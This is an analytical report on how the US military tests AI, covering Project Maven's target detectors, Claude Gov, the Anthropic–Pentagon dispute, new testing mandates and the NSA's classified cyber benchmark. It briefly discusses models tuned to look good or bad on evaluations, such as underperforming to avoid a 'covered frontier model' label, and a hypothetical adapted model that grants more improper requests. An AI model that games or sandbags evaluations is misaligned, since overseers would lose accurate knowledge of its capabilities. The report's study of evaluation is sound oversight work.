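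The name Maven covers both the detection models, which come from many companies, and the platform that passes target information from the analyst to the commander to the firing unit. The models and the platform can fail separately. A detector may miss a tank, or the platform may pair a correctly identified tank with an outdated location.

### Why the detectors have one customer

Software that recognizes objects has many civilian buyers and a long history of public tests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, describes ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs labeled photographs. A program was marked wrong if the right label wasn't among its top five guesses. The winner's error rate was 15.3% in 2012, and by 2015 a newer program reached 4.94%, slightly below the human rate of 5.1%.

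Such results were poor evidence of how well a model would work on drone video. Maven bought commercial models, some of which had been trained to recognize wedding cakes and bridal veils, and retrained them on the Pentagon's own data. A detector for missile launchers seen from above has no obvious civilian use, and outsiders can't check one because the images and labels they would need are classified. Maven's budget is also classified, and the program has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

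The Maven Smart System is a partial exception because NATO acquired its own version in 2025. Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that ten member countries were lining up for it. Allies could provide a second evaluation of the platform, and of the detectors if they received them and had suitable images of their own.

The Pentagon also has a choice of sellers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counts at least 21 companies that worked on the system, and Probasco's interviews suggested there may have been as many as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped suppliers, partly based on soldiers' feedback. This allows some of the comparison between products that a market provides, though one buyer still sets the standard.

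Suppliers could also leave the project. Google declined to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested in 2018. Another company then maintained Google's models until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

### An update that made the model worse

Maven's first staff had no experience testing AI, and DOT&E had no guidance to give them (it still had none in December 2022). The staff turned to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Army and Air Force research laboratories, and several companies. Suppliers handed over their test results, but Maven's team repeated the tests on data the suppliers had never seen.

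This proved useful in 2019 or 2020. Every earlier update to one of the models had improved it, but a new version scored worse than the one already in use. The team tested it on more data and got the same result. They held the update back, even though users needed it immediately and the fault could have been in the test.

It then discovered that the supplier had lost several key data scientists. Their replacements, who didn't know the model as well, had delivered a version without testing it enough. The model went through more training and testing before it reached users.

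Unlike the reviewers of TRW's warhead software, who depended on data that the contractors selected, Maven's team had its own data. It also understood the results and could refuse delivery. The team was competent but less independent, since it also had the job of getting AI into use quickly. The Applied Physics Laboratory also had two roles, helping with the testing and working on a platform for displaying Maven's results. The account comes partly from insiders, since the National Academies committee included Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which took over Maven's testing methods. One case in which the team caught a bad update also can't show how many others got through.

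Maven's staff and users had to agree that a model performed adequately compared with the existing system without AI, and they had no fixed pass mark. That was reasonable when nobody knew what to expect from the technology, but people who want a new tool can easily lower an unwritten standard.

### Soldiers as testers

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys quickly to crises, began using the Maven Smart System for targeting practice. In an exercise that summer at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, the software scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the target. After they confirmed it, the software sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

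This became a regular series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco explains that the exercises began with simple simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they soon learned whether a change had helped. Soldiers noticed, for example, that a detector did worse when the weather changed, and the developers improved the detector.

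The exercises also showed a large gain in efficiency. A cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had the support of more than 2,000 staff. But General Michael Kurilla, who championed the work, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and a fast cell can still be inaccurate. Army leaders want a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about what to strike or leave alone. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

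The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies the government with intelligence from satellite images, now runs the Maven program. The agency is well placed to test target-detection software because it has the images and the analysts. But it is also responsible for the program's success, and outsiders have little basis for judging how strict its tests are.

### 60% for the software, 84% for people

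*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the corps's evaluations, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry call these the most recent public test data. The corps helped develop the system, so it deserves some credit for producing unfavorable figures. But the figures are now old, and today's models may be much better.

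It's also unclear whether the 60% is the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its labels that were right. Snow can affect both. Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models weren't adapted to snow or to tanks. The Americans collected more satellite pictures, had companies retrain the models overnight, and used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material.

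In 2024, Maven's software was worse than human analysts at identifying objects, scoring 60% to their 84%, although a member of the Maven team once told Manson, in an argument about attacks on friendly troops, that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But the software can examine many more images. Suppose both figures are shares of real objects found, and an analyst has time for only 100 of 1,000 images, each with the same number of objects. The analyst finds 84% of the objects in those 100 images, or about 8% of the total, while the software examines all 1,000 and finds 60% of the total. Modern War Institute (2026) likewise writes that algorithms can beat people at scale "but not necessarily in accuracy".

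### Counting false alerts

Maven's testers scored detectors mainly on two measures:

recall = real targets flagged ÷ all real targets

precision = real targets flagged ÷ everything flagged

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are right. Testers also need a rule for how much the detector's box must overlap the real object for a detection to count.

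Suppose 50 of 10,000 objects in a region are missile launchers. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It flags 45 launchers and about 100 other objects (1% of 9,950), so its precision is:

45 ÷ (45 + 99.5) ≈ 31%

More than two-thirds of the detector's alerts are wrong, and it misses five launchers, yet it classifies about 99% of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would score even higher, at 99.5%, so a single "accuracy" figure can be very misleading.

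Suppose snow lowers the detection rate to 60% and doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%. The detector then finds 30 launchers and raises 199 false alerts, so only about 13% of its alerts are right. A test in good weather would not have revealed this problem.

People can remove many of the false alerts. In the first example, an analyst who keeps all 45 launchers and rejects 90 of the 100 false alerts leaves a list that is 82% correct. A tired or rushed analyst who rejects only 50 leaves a list that is 47% correct with the same software. The 2024 figures compared people against the software, but it would be more useful to measure how well people do when they use it.

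### What a proper test would include

The National Academies committee wanted to compare people and AI working together with each working alone, as the Defense Innovation Unit later requested. It said the human-AI team should also outperform its own earlier version. The committee conceded that this is hard to measure and that early AI models often do worse than what they replace.

*Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army) describes plans for a standardized eight-hour course for Maven's operators. A realistic test should therefore use soldiers with about that much training, not the specialists who helped build the system.

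The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that testers can't try every input or easily generalize from a few results, because the number of possible inputs is enormous, a small change in the input can change a model's output, and developers keep altering the system. It recommends that testers be involved from the start of development and study whether operators trust the system as much as it deserves. The guidebook doesn't report test results, and it leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to later editions.

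Updates are the hardest part to test in wartime. The National Academies committee agreed with DOT&E that any system whose output can lead directly to lethal force needs an operational test before each substantive update is used. The test can be simulated if the conditions are realistic. It should cover the old conditions as well as the new ones, because a model retrained for snow might get worse at recognizing vehicles on sand.

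Overnight retraining leaves little time to evaluate the new model. But one company that worked on Maven had cut evaluation time from months to hours, so a quick check on held-back images should be possible even overnight. The committee cautioned that such evaluation tools mostly test a model without the rest of the system or its operators.

Someone also has to decide how many errors are acceptable, which depends on where the fighting is. Some officials told Manson that a detector can be less precise in a sea battle than in a city, once civilian ships have had time to leave. That seems right, though someone would have to confirm that the ships had left.

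### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Bateman and Manson. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets. They put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

None of these numbers is a count of what Maven's detectors found. Manson says the language models, whose suppliers have since changed, speed up the steps after targets are found but don't find targets in pictures themselves. Some targets may also have been on lists the military drew up before the war. Central Command told her that it uses AI to generate "points of interest", a military term for everything that comes before a decision to target.

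An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. The 5,000 figure must describe capacity rather than the actual pace of strikes in Iran, because at that rate the military would have carried out all 13,000 strikes in less than three days.

Much less is public about Maven's mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody "inside or outside the program" can say how many of its identifications in the campaign were correct. They are probably right about outsiders, but they can't easily know what classified records the program keeps. Multiplying the 1,000 targets by the 2024 error rate of 40% would not give a reliable count of mistaken strikes, because the models have changed since then, people review their output, and many targets may have come from other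 sources.

One strike hit an Iranian school and killed 156 people, including 120 children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a specific AI error. This is a reason to test the whole targeting process, because a detector can correctly identify a building even when the database is wrong about who uses it.

### Can use in war replace a test?

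Cukor pushed the military to use barely tested AI in real wars. He argued that this was the only way to improve it and to give a new generation of fighters the skill and trust to use it. Maven's history partly supports his argument. Troops in Somalia quickly found that the early models were bad, and use in the war in Ukraine showed that the models struggled in snow, a problem the developers then worked on. Submarine crews had similarly discovered the Mark 14 torpedo's faults by using it in war. The National Academies committee considered it certain that models in use will meet conditions missing from their training data.

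Testing a system before it is used can also give false confidence. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot air defense system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. They blame operators' habit of trusting its automatic mode. But they also say the Patriot had been tested for decades, so their example shows the limits of testing as well as the danger of skipping it.

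Users learn about only some of the software's errors in war. An analyst who checks an alert may notice that the "tank" is a tree, but there is no alert to check when the software misses a real tank. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, from the military's media service, DVIDS, praises Maven for letting analysts bypass hours of tedious monitoring, but those hours were also a chance to notice what the software had missed. After a strike, somebody has to find out what was really there, which may be impossible in enemy territory.

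Speed makes targets harder to check. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the ability to verify or cross-check targets is quietly eroding. Kane and Chaudhry point to Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine. Officers put its error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. Reviewers spent around 20 seconds on each decision. Israel's military disputes parts of this account.

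Exercises are better than war for measuring errors, because the organizers can record where they put every vehicle. They can count both misses and false alerts, repeat the trial in snow, and compare soldiers with and without the software. But an exercise run by the unit that developed the system isn't independent, and a few old tanks on a familiar range may be much easier to find than an enemy who is hiding.

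Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent tests at universities and federally funded centers. The tests would use classified data, compare models with human analysts, and be repeated for each version of a model. Congress has already authorized a testing "sandbox" and a team to evaluate AI. They report that the department had missed the deadlines for both by August 2026.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Shanahan also thinks the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI, though he considers the services the best testers in the world.

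### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main relevant policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI, according to the National Academies study. Manson, writing in March 2026, summarizes the policy as calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". She considers this vague and thinks it implies that a person must supervise the weapon rather than make each decision.

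Maven doesn't fire anything by itself, so it's unclear how far the directive applies to it. But General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it used Maven to help Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it is a weapons system, according to Kraus. He added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Another officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession.

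That officer was exercising some judgment, but the word "appropriate" doesn't specify how long a person should look at each target or how often the software is allowed to be wrong. In early 2026 the same word became a sticking point in the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic over the military use of Claude.

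## Frontier models adapted for classified networks

Maven's object detectors have only one serious customer, but the language models now used alongside them come from companies that sell to everybody. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a company may adapt one before it goes onto a classified network. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built only for US national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies were already using the models, and only people working in classified environments could access them.

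Anthropic changed the models in response to feedback from these customers. Claude Gov refuses less often when handling classified material. The company says the model also understands intelligence and defense documents better, is more proficient in important languages and dialects, and interprets cybersecurity data better. Anthropic suggested uses ranging from strategic planning to threat assessment, and said the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models".

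### What the same tests can establish

The assurance has some value, because a company that runs the same tests on both versions can see whether the adaptation damaged anything, for instance by making the model more willing to help someone build a weapon. Maven's testers caught their supplier's bad update with a similar comparison. But Anthropic's announcement gives no scores, so outsiders can't compare Claude Gov's results with the public model's.

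The change in refusals creates a subtler problem for safety tests, which measure refusals among other things. Refusing to process a document marked secret may be reasonable when a member of the public pastes it in, but it is a malfunction when the user is a cleared analyst on a classified network. The same test may therefore need to be scored differently for each version of the model.

Suppose the public version refuses 30 of 100 legitimate requests from analysts and 95 of 100 improper ones, such as looking up a former partner in an intelligence database. After the adaptation, it refuses only 5 of the legitimate requests, but also only 85 of the improper ones. Analysts would quickly notice the improvement. They might never notice that the model now grants 15 improper requests instead of 5, because most analysts don't make any. There is no public evidence that Claude Gov has this fault, but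 only a test with both kinds of request could rule it out.

Safety testing also mainly checks whether a model will do something harmful. It doesn't establish that Claude Gov translates a dialect correctly, and an analyst who needs the translation usually can't check it. The tests every Claude model undergoes presumably use mostly unclassified text, while intelligence reports are full of codewords, abbreviations and gaps.

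The agency may then connect the model to live intelligence, search tools and other software, which Anthropic's standard tests can't fully reproduce. The surrounding system can also make a model less useful. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who pays for Claude at home and reports doing in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a model's public scores may overstate what government staff can do with it.

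Outsiders also can't observe the users. Grok's users could publicize its faults, but a cleared analyst who publicized a classified model's faults could go to prison. Analysts can report faults to their agency, which can pass them on to Anthropic to fix, but the agency decides who else hears about them.

### A dispute over contract terms

Nine months after the announcement, the Department of Defense ordered Claude removed from its systems. The dispute began over what the contract allowed, not over a failed test.

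Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as described in the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

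The department argues that defense software must be available for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for refusing the government's terms.

The department acted under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled against one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Her ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk.

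Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, though three cases are weak support for a forecast.

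The dispute may make other suppliers hesitate to prohibit uses for which they think their models are too unreliable. Such a prohibition is a crude form of evaluation by the people who know the model best. Suppliers can still warn the department without prohibiting the use, but a warning is easier to ignore.

### Twenty-five power users

The department began testing replacements at the start of March, three days after Hegseth first declared Anthropic a risk. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, describes a trial in five military commands around the world. The 25 "power users" in the trial, who already used the department's AI tools heavily, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from the Maven Smart System.

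A senior official said the aim was to find out which models best supported military operations. The models answered the same questions differently, and the testers got better results by varying the wording for each one. Users were less opposed to trying alternatives to Claude than the department had expected. The official wouldn't share measurements or rankings, but said the department might consider publishing the final evaluation.

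This was a sensible way to start. Users quickly notice if a model is slow or ignores half of a question, and they may not use a tool they dislike. But they can also prefer a model that gives confident, well-written answers that are wrong. To check an answer about an enemy's air defenses, someone has to know where they really were.

Twenty-five users are also too few to show which of two closely matched models users prefer. If each user chose between two equally appealing models, at least 17 of the 25 would pick the same one about 11% of the time by chance. At least 18 would have to agree for that probability to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

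The official thought that different models might suit different situations, which would be even harder to establish. If each command had five users choosing between two equally appealing models, the chance that all five users in at least one command would choose the same model is about 28%. The department could easily mistake that agreement for a regional preference.

Power users are also unrepresentative because they know how to reword a question until a model does well, whereas an officer with a day's training may take the first answer. Some participants had expected to prefer Anthropic's model. If they knew which company's model they were using, its reputation could have influenced them. The department could easily prevent this by hiding the models' names.

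The department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by September 10, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The 180 days had run out on September 2, but he expected the department to finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched "months ago". Michael told reporters that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them".

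Michael may well be right, and speed is valuable in a targeting system. But a model can be fast and well liked without being accurate, and Michael was in a public fight with the company whose product he was criticizing. He also didn't say which version of Claude he was comparing with the newer ChatGPT. The department may have run stricter tests in secret, but it hasn't published any results.

The department had the material for a better test. Analysts had been putting questions to Claude for months, and in some cases the facts must have come out later. The department could give those questions to each candidate and check the answers against those facts. Public benchmarks often have the weakness that models may have learned the answers in training, but that couldn't have happened here as long as the questions had stayed classified. The evaluators would have to remove any information that arrived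 after the original question.

### More models on GenAI.mil

The department's unclassified platform has also gained suppliers. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and more than 3 million potential users. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A dispute over terms had ended plans to add Claude.

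All three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance concerns the security of the system that holds the data, not the accuracy of the models' answers, so a cleared model can still invent a regulation.

User numbers don't show that the tool improves the work either. One official told Vincent that staff can't bring in work unless they have "run it through AI at least once". The official wanted to force people to learn, which may be a good idea, but orders like this increase the user count whether or not the tool helps.

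### Does buying several models restore competition?

Michael says that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. Trump made the use of several suppliers a government-wide policy in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the national security agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors.

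This gives the government some of the benefits of a market, because a supplier that can be replaced has more reason to fix faults. The agency can also ask several models the same question and have an analyst review the answers that differ. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so disagreement exposes most errors. If half of each model's mistakes are shared, both are wrong on 5%. Frontier models are trained on much of the same public text, so some overlap is likely, as it was between the two nuclear weapons laboratories.

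But one buyer still sets the standard, as with Maven's suppliers. If the buyer's test rewards the wrong thing, it will rank all three models badly.

Each added supplier also means more testing. Michael expects rivals to match Anthropic's best capabilities with new releases every month or two. If three suppliers each deliver a new version every two months, the department has to evaluate 18 versions a year, compared with six from a single supplier. With the same number of testers, each version gets a third as much attention.

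The policy may also discourage some suppliers. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law permits. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency could keep an excluded company's model for comparison. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

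Buying several models helps the department negotiate and maintain its supply more than it helps the department judge whether any of them is good enough.

### Who has to test them now

Congress gave much of the job to a new team. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the Defense Department to set up a cross-functional team with members from many offices. The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models that covers performance standards, test procedures, security, and documentation of how the models were developed. The department must then use the framework to assess every major AI system.

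NSPM-11 requires the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to propose a separate set of standard methods for testing AI for national security. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if money is available, and for an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

| Task | Required by | Deadline | Status |
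|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the assessment team | Section 1533 | June 1, 2026 | Missed as of August 2026 |
| Update the autonomous weapons directive | NSPM-11 | September 3, 2026 | Unclear |
| Submit standard test methods | NSPM-11 | October 3, 2026 | Unclear |
| Choose offices to lead on each use of AI | Section 1533 | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Finish the assessment framework | Section 1533 | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
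| Assess all major AI systems | Section 1533 | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

Kane and Chaudhry reported that the department missed its deadline to set up the team. There seems to be no public confirmation that it has done so since, or that it met either deadline under NSPM-11. The test methods go first to two White House officials for review and are published only "where appropriate", so the agencies could have met the October deadline without the public knowing.

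The team's membership and purpose raise a question about its independence. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) heads it. Its required members include the officials in charge of buying for each military department but not DOT&E, the independent test office, though the Secretary of Defense can add it. Congress also defined the team's purpose partly as enabling "rapid development or procurement", so the people judging the models are also responsible for getting them into use.

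The definition of a major system leaves another gap because, among other conditions, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year. A general model on a classified network could easily qualify, but strike-planning software used only by 20-person headquarters cells would need 25 such cells to reach the threshold. A secret tool with a few dozen users might therefore escape the required assessment, however important its decisions are.

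Section 6603 of the same act sets a separate requirement for intelligence agencies. It covers the use of public AI models in classified environments and calls for testing standards for common uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). With at least three sets of rules on the way, agencies may repeat each other's work, though a second team sometimes finds what the first one missed.

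One clause of NSPM-11 could make testing easier by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Testers could then evaluate each new version before it replaces the old one. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable a system on its own. This protects troops from losing a tool during a mission, but it also means that a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would have to persuade the government to act.

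### Three posts out of ten

The CDAO's office has kept its name but lost rank. Its head previously reported to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025, the office moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026). The under secretary, Michael, also set up the board that can waive test rules.

The office's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to streamline rules that slow adoption. GAO found that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight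 Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

The department had reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each member of the division, and officials thought the real number was higher. The ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the department leaves most of the practical work to the military services and agencies. Maven's testers, for instance, don't work for this division. But the central office is supposed to give the services and agencies guidance and tools, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026.

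The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Its members were busy with other projects, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and four hadn't identified its operational risks. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes two answers that bear directly on adapted models. The Marine Corps reported that the tools for responsible AI weren't available in the classified environment, and the Air Force complained that suppliers didn't reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms. GAO acknowledged that ten cases can't represent the whole department,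 and most of the answers date from the summer of 2025. The Marine Corps' answer is still worrying, because outsiders can't make up for the missing tools in a classified environment.

The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. GAO has not yet marked either recommendation as complete.

### The NSA's secret benchmark

The NSA has a different evaluation job under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The benchmark should measure how well a model performs tasks such as finding software weaknesses that a hacker could exploit. The NSA's director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

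Under a voluntary program, a developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The order rules out a mandatory license. The benchmark was due by August 1, but it's unclear whether the agencies met that date. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order didn't specify the resources for the benchmark or provide new money.

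The government shares the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the order doesn't require it to share them with Congress or the public. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to a benchmark "you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He pointed out that a company that declines to join the program can still be given the label. His objection applies most clearly to models already on sale, since the NSA can't easily test an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates.

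There are good reasons to keep the questions secret. A realistic test might contain unpatched software flaws or reveal what the NSA knows about attacking computers. Secrecy also stops developers from tuning their models to the questions, as the hidden data did in TrojAI.

Secrecy also hides the NSA's own mistakes. A test might mark a working attack as a failure, or use problems so old that every model solves them. The agency has the expertise to judge hacking ability, but it also breaks into foreign computers and may want to use the capabilities it is measuring. This gives it a reason to understand them well, and perhaps to prefer some release decisions over others.

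The NSA could publish how it scores models and how certain it is of the results while keeping the test cases classified. It could also let cleared outside experts inspect those cases, and it could give each developer enough detail to challenge a score. None of these steps would show an attacker how to exploit a particular flaw.

### Dangerous and useful are different verdicts

The NSA's benchmark is meant to show whether a model could be dangerous if the public had access to it, but it can't show whether the model is fit for the government's own use, even for hacking.

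Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a certain kind of computer. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has a 99.5% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995

A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten is dangerous to the public because an attacker can keep trying, will know when an attempt works, and can ignore the failures. The same model is nearly useless to a military unit that gets only one attempt, at a fixed time.

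Evaluators therefore need different methods to test for danger and for fitness. To test for danger, they should give the model expert users, good tools and many attempts, because a determined criminal would do the same. To test for fitness, they should have ordinary staff use the model on their actual equipment, and count every failure. Although the department was choosing a product, the 25 power users were closer to the conditions for a danger test.

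Evaluators have to watch for models tuned to the test when a developer is selling to the military, because the developer wants a high score. But a developer would prefer a low score if it wants to avoid the NSA's label, so the NSA has to make sure it has seen everything the model can do.

### What the Commerce Department can add

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's group for testing advanced AI. It is part of NIST, which ran the hidden tests for TrojAI. CAISI has no stake in a military program, and neither would the center that the Federation of American Scientists wants Commerce to sponsor.

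CAISI also has experience getting access from developers. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after public release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't cover every leading company or require public reporting of the tests. CAISI's results could therefore be independent of the military but still not open to outside criticism.

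The Commerce Department has a small part in the new arrangements. The executive order only requires the agencies developing the benchmark to consult the department through NIST. NSPM-11 isn't addressed to the Secretary of Commerce and gives the department no task. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, describes this as moving testing from a civilian standards body to the national security agencies. That makes sense for secret data and missions. Nguyen also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation, a term that doesn't appear in NSPM-11.

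CAISI and a cleared team could divide the work, with CAISI testing the commercial model thoroughly and the cleared team concentrating on what the supplier changed for the classified version and how that version performs with real data and users. Section 1533 allows for this, because the framework it requires must include procedures for using other agencies' assessments. The cleared team would still have to repeat some of CAISI's tests, since a small change to a model can have unintended effects. It would also need a reliable list of the changes. The framework's documentation rules could require suppliers to provide one, but the framework isn't due until June 2027.
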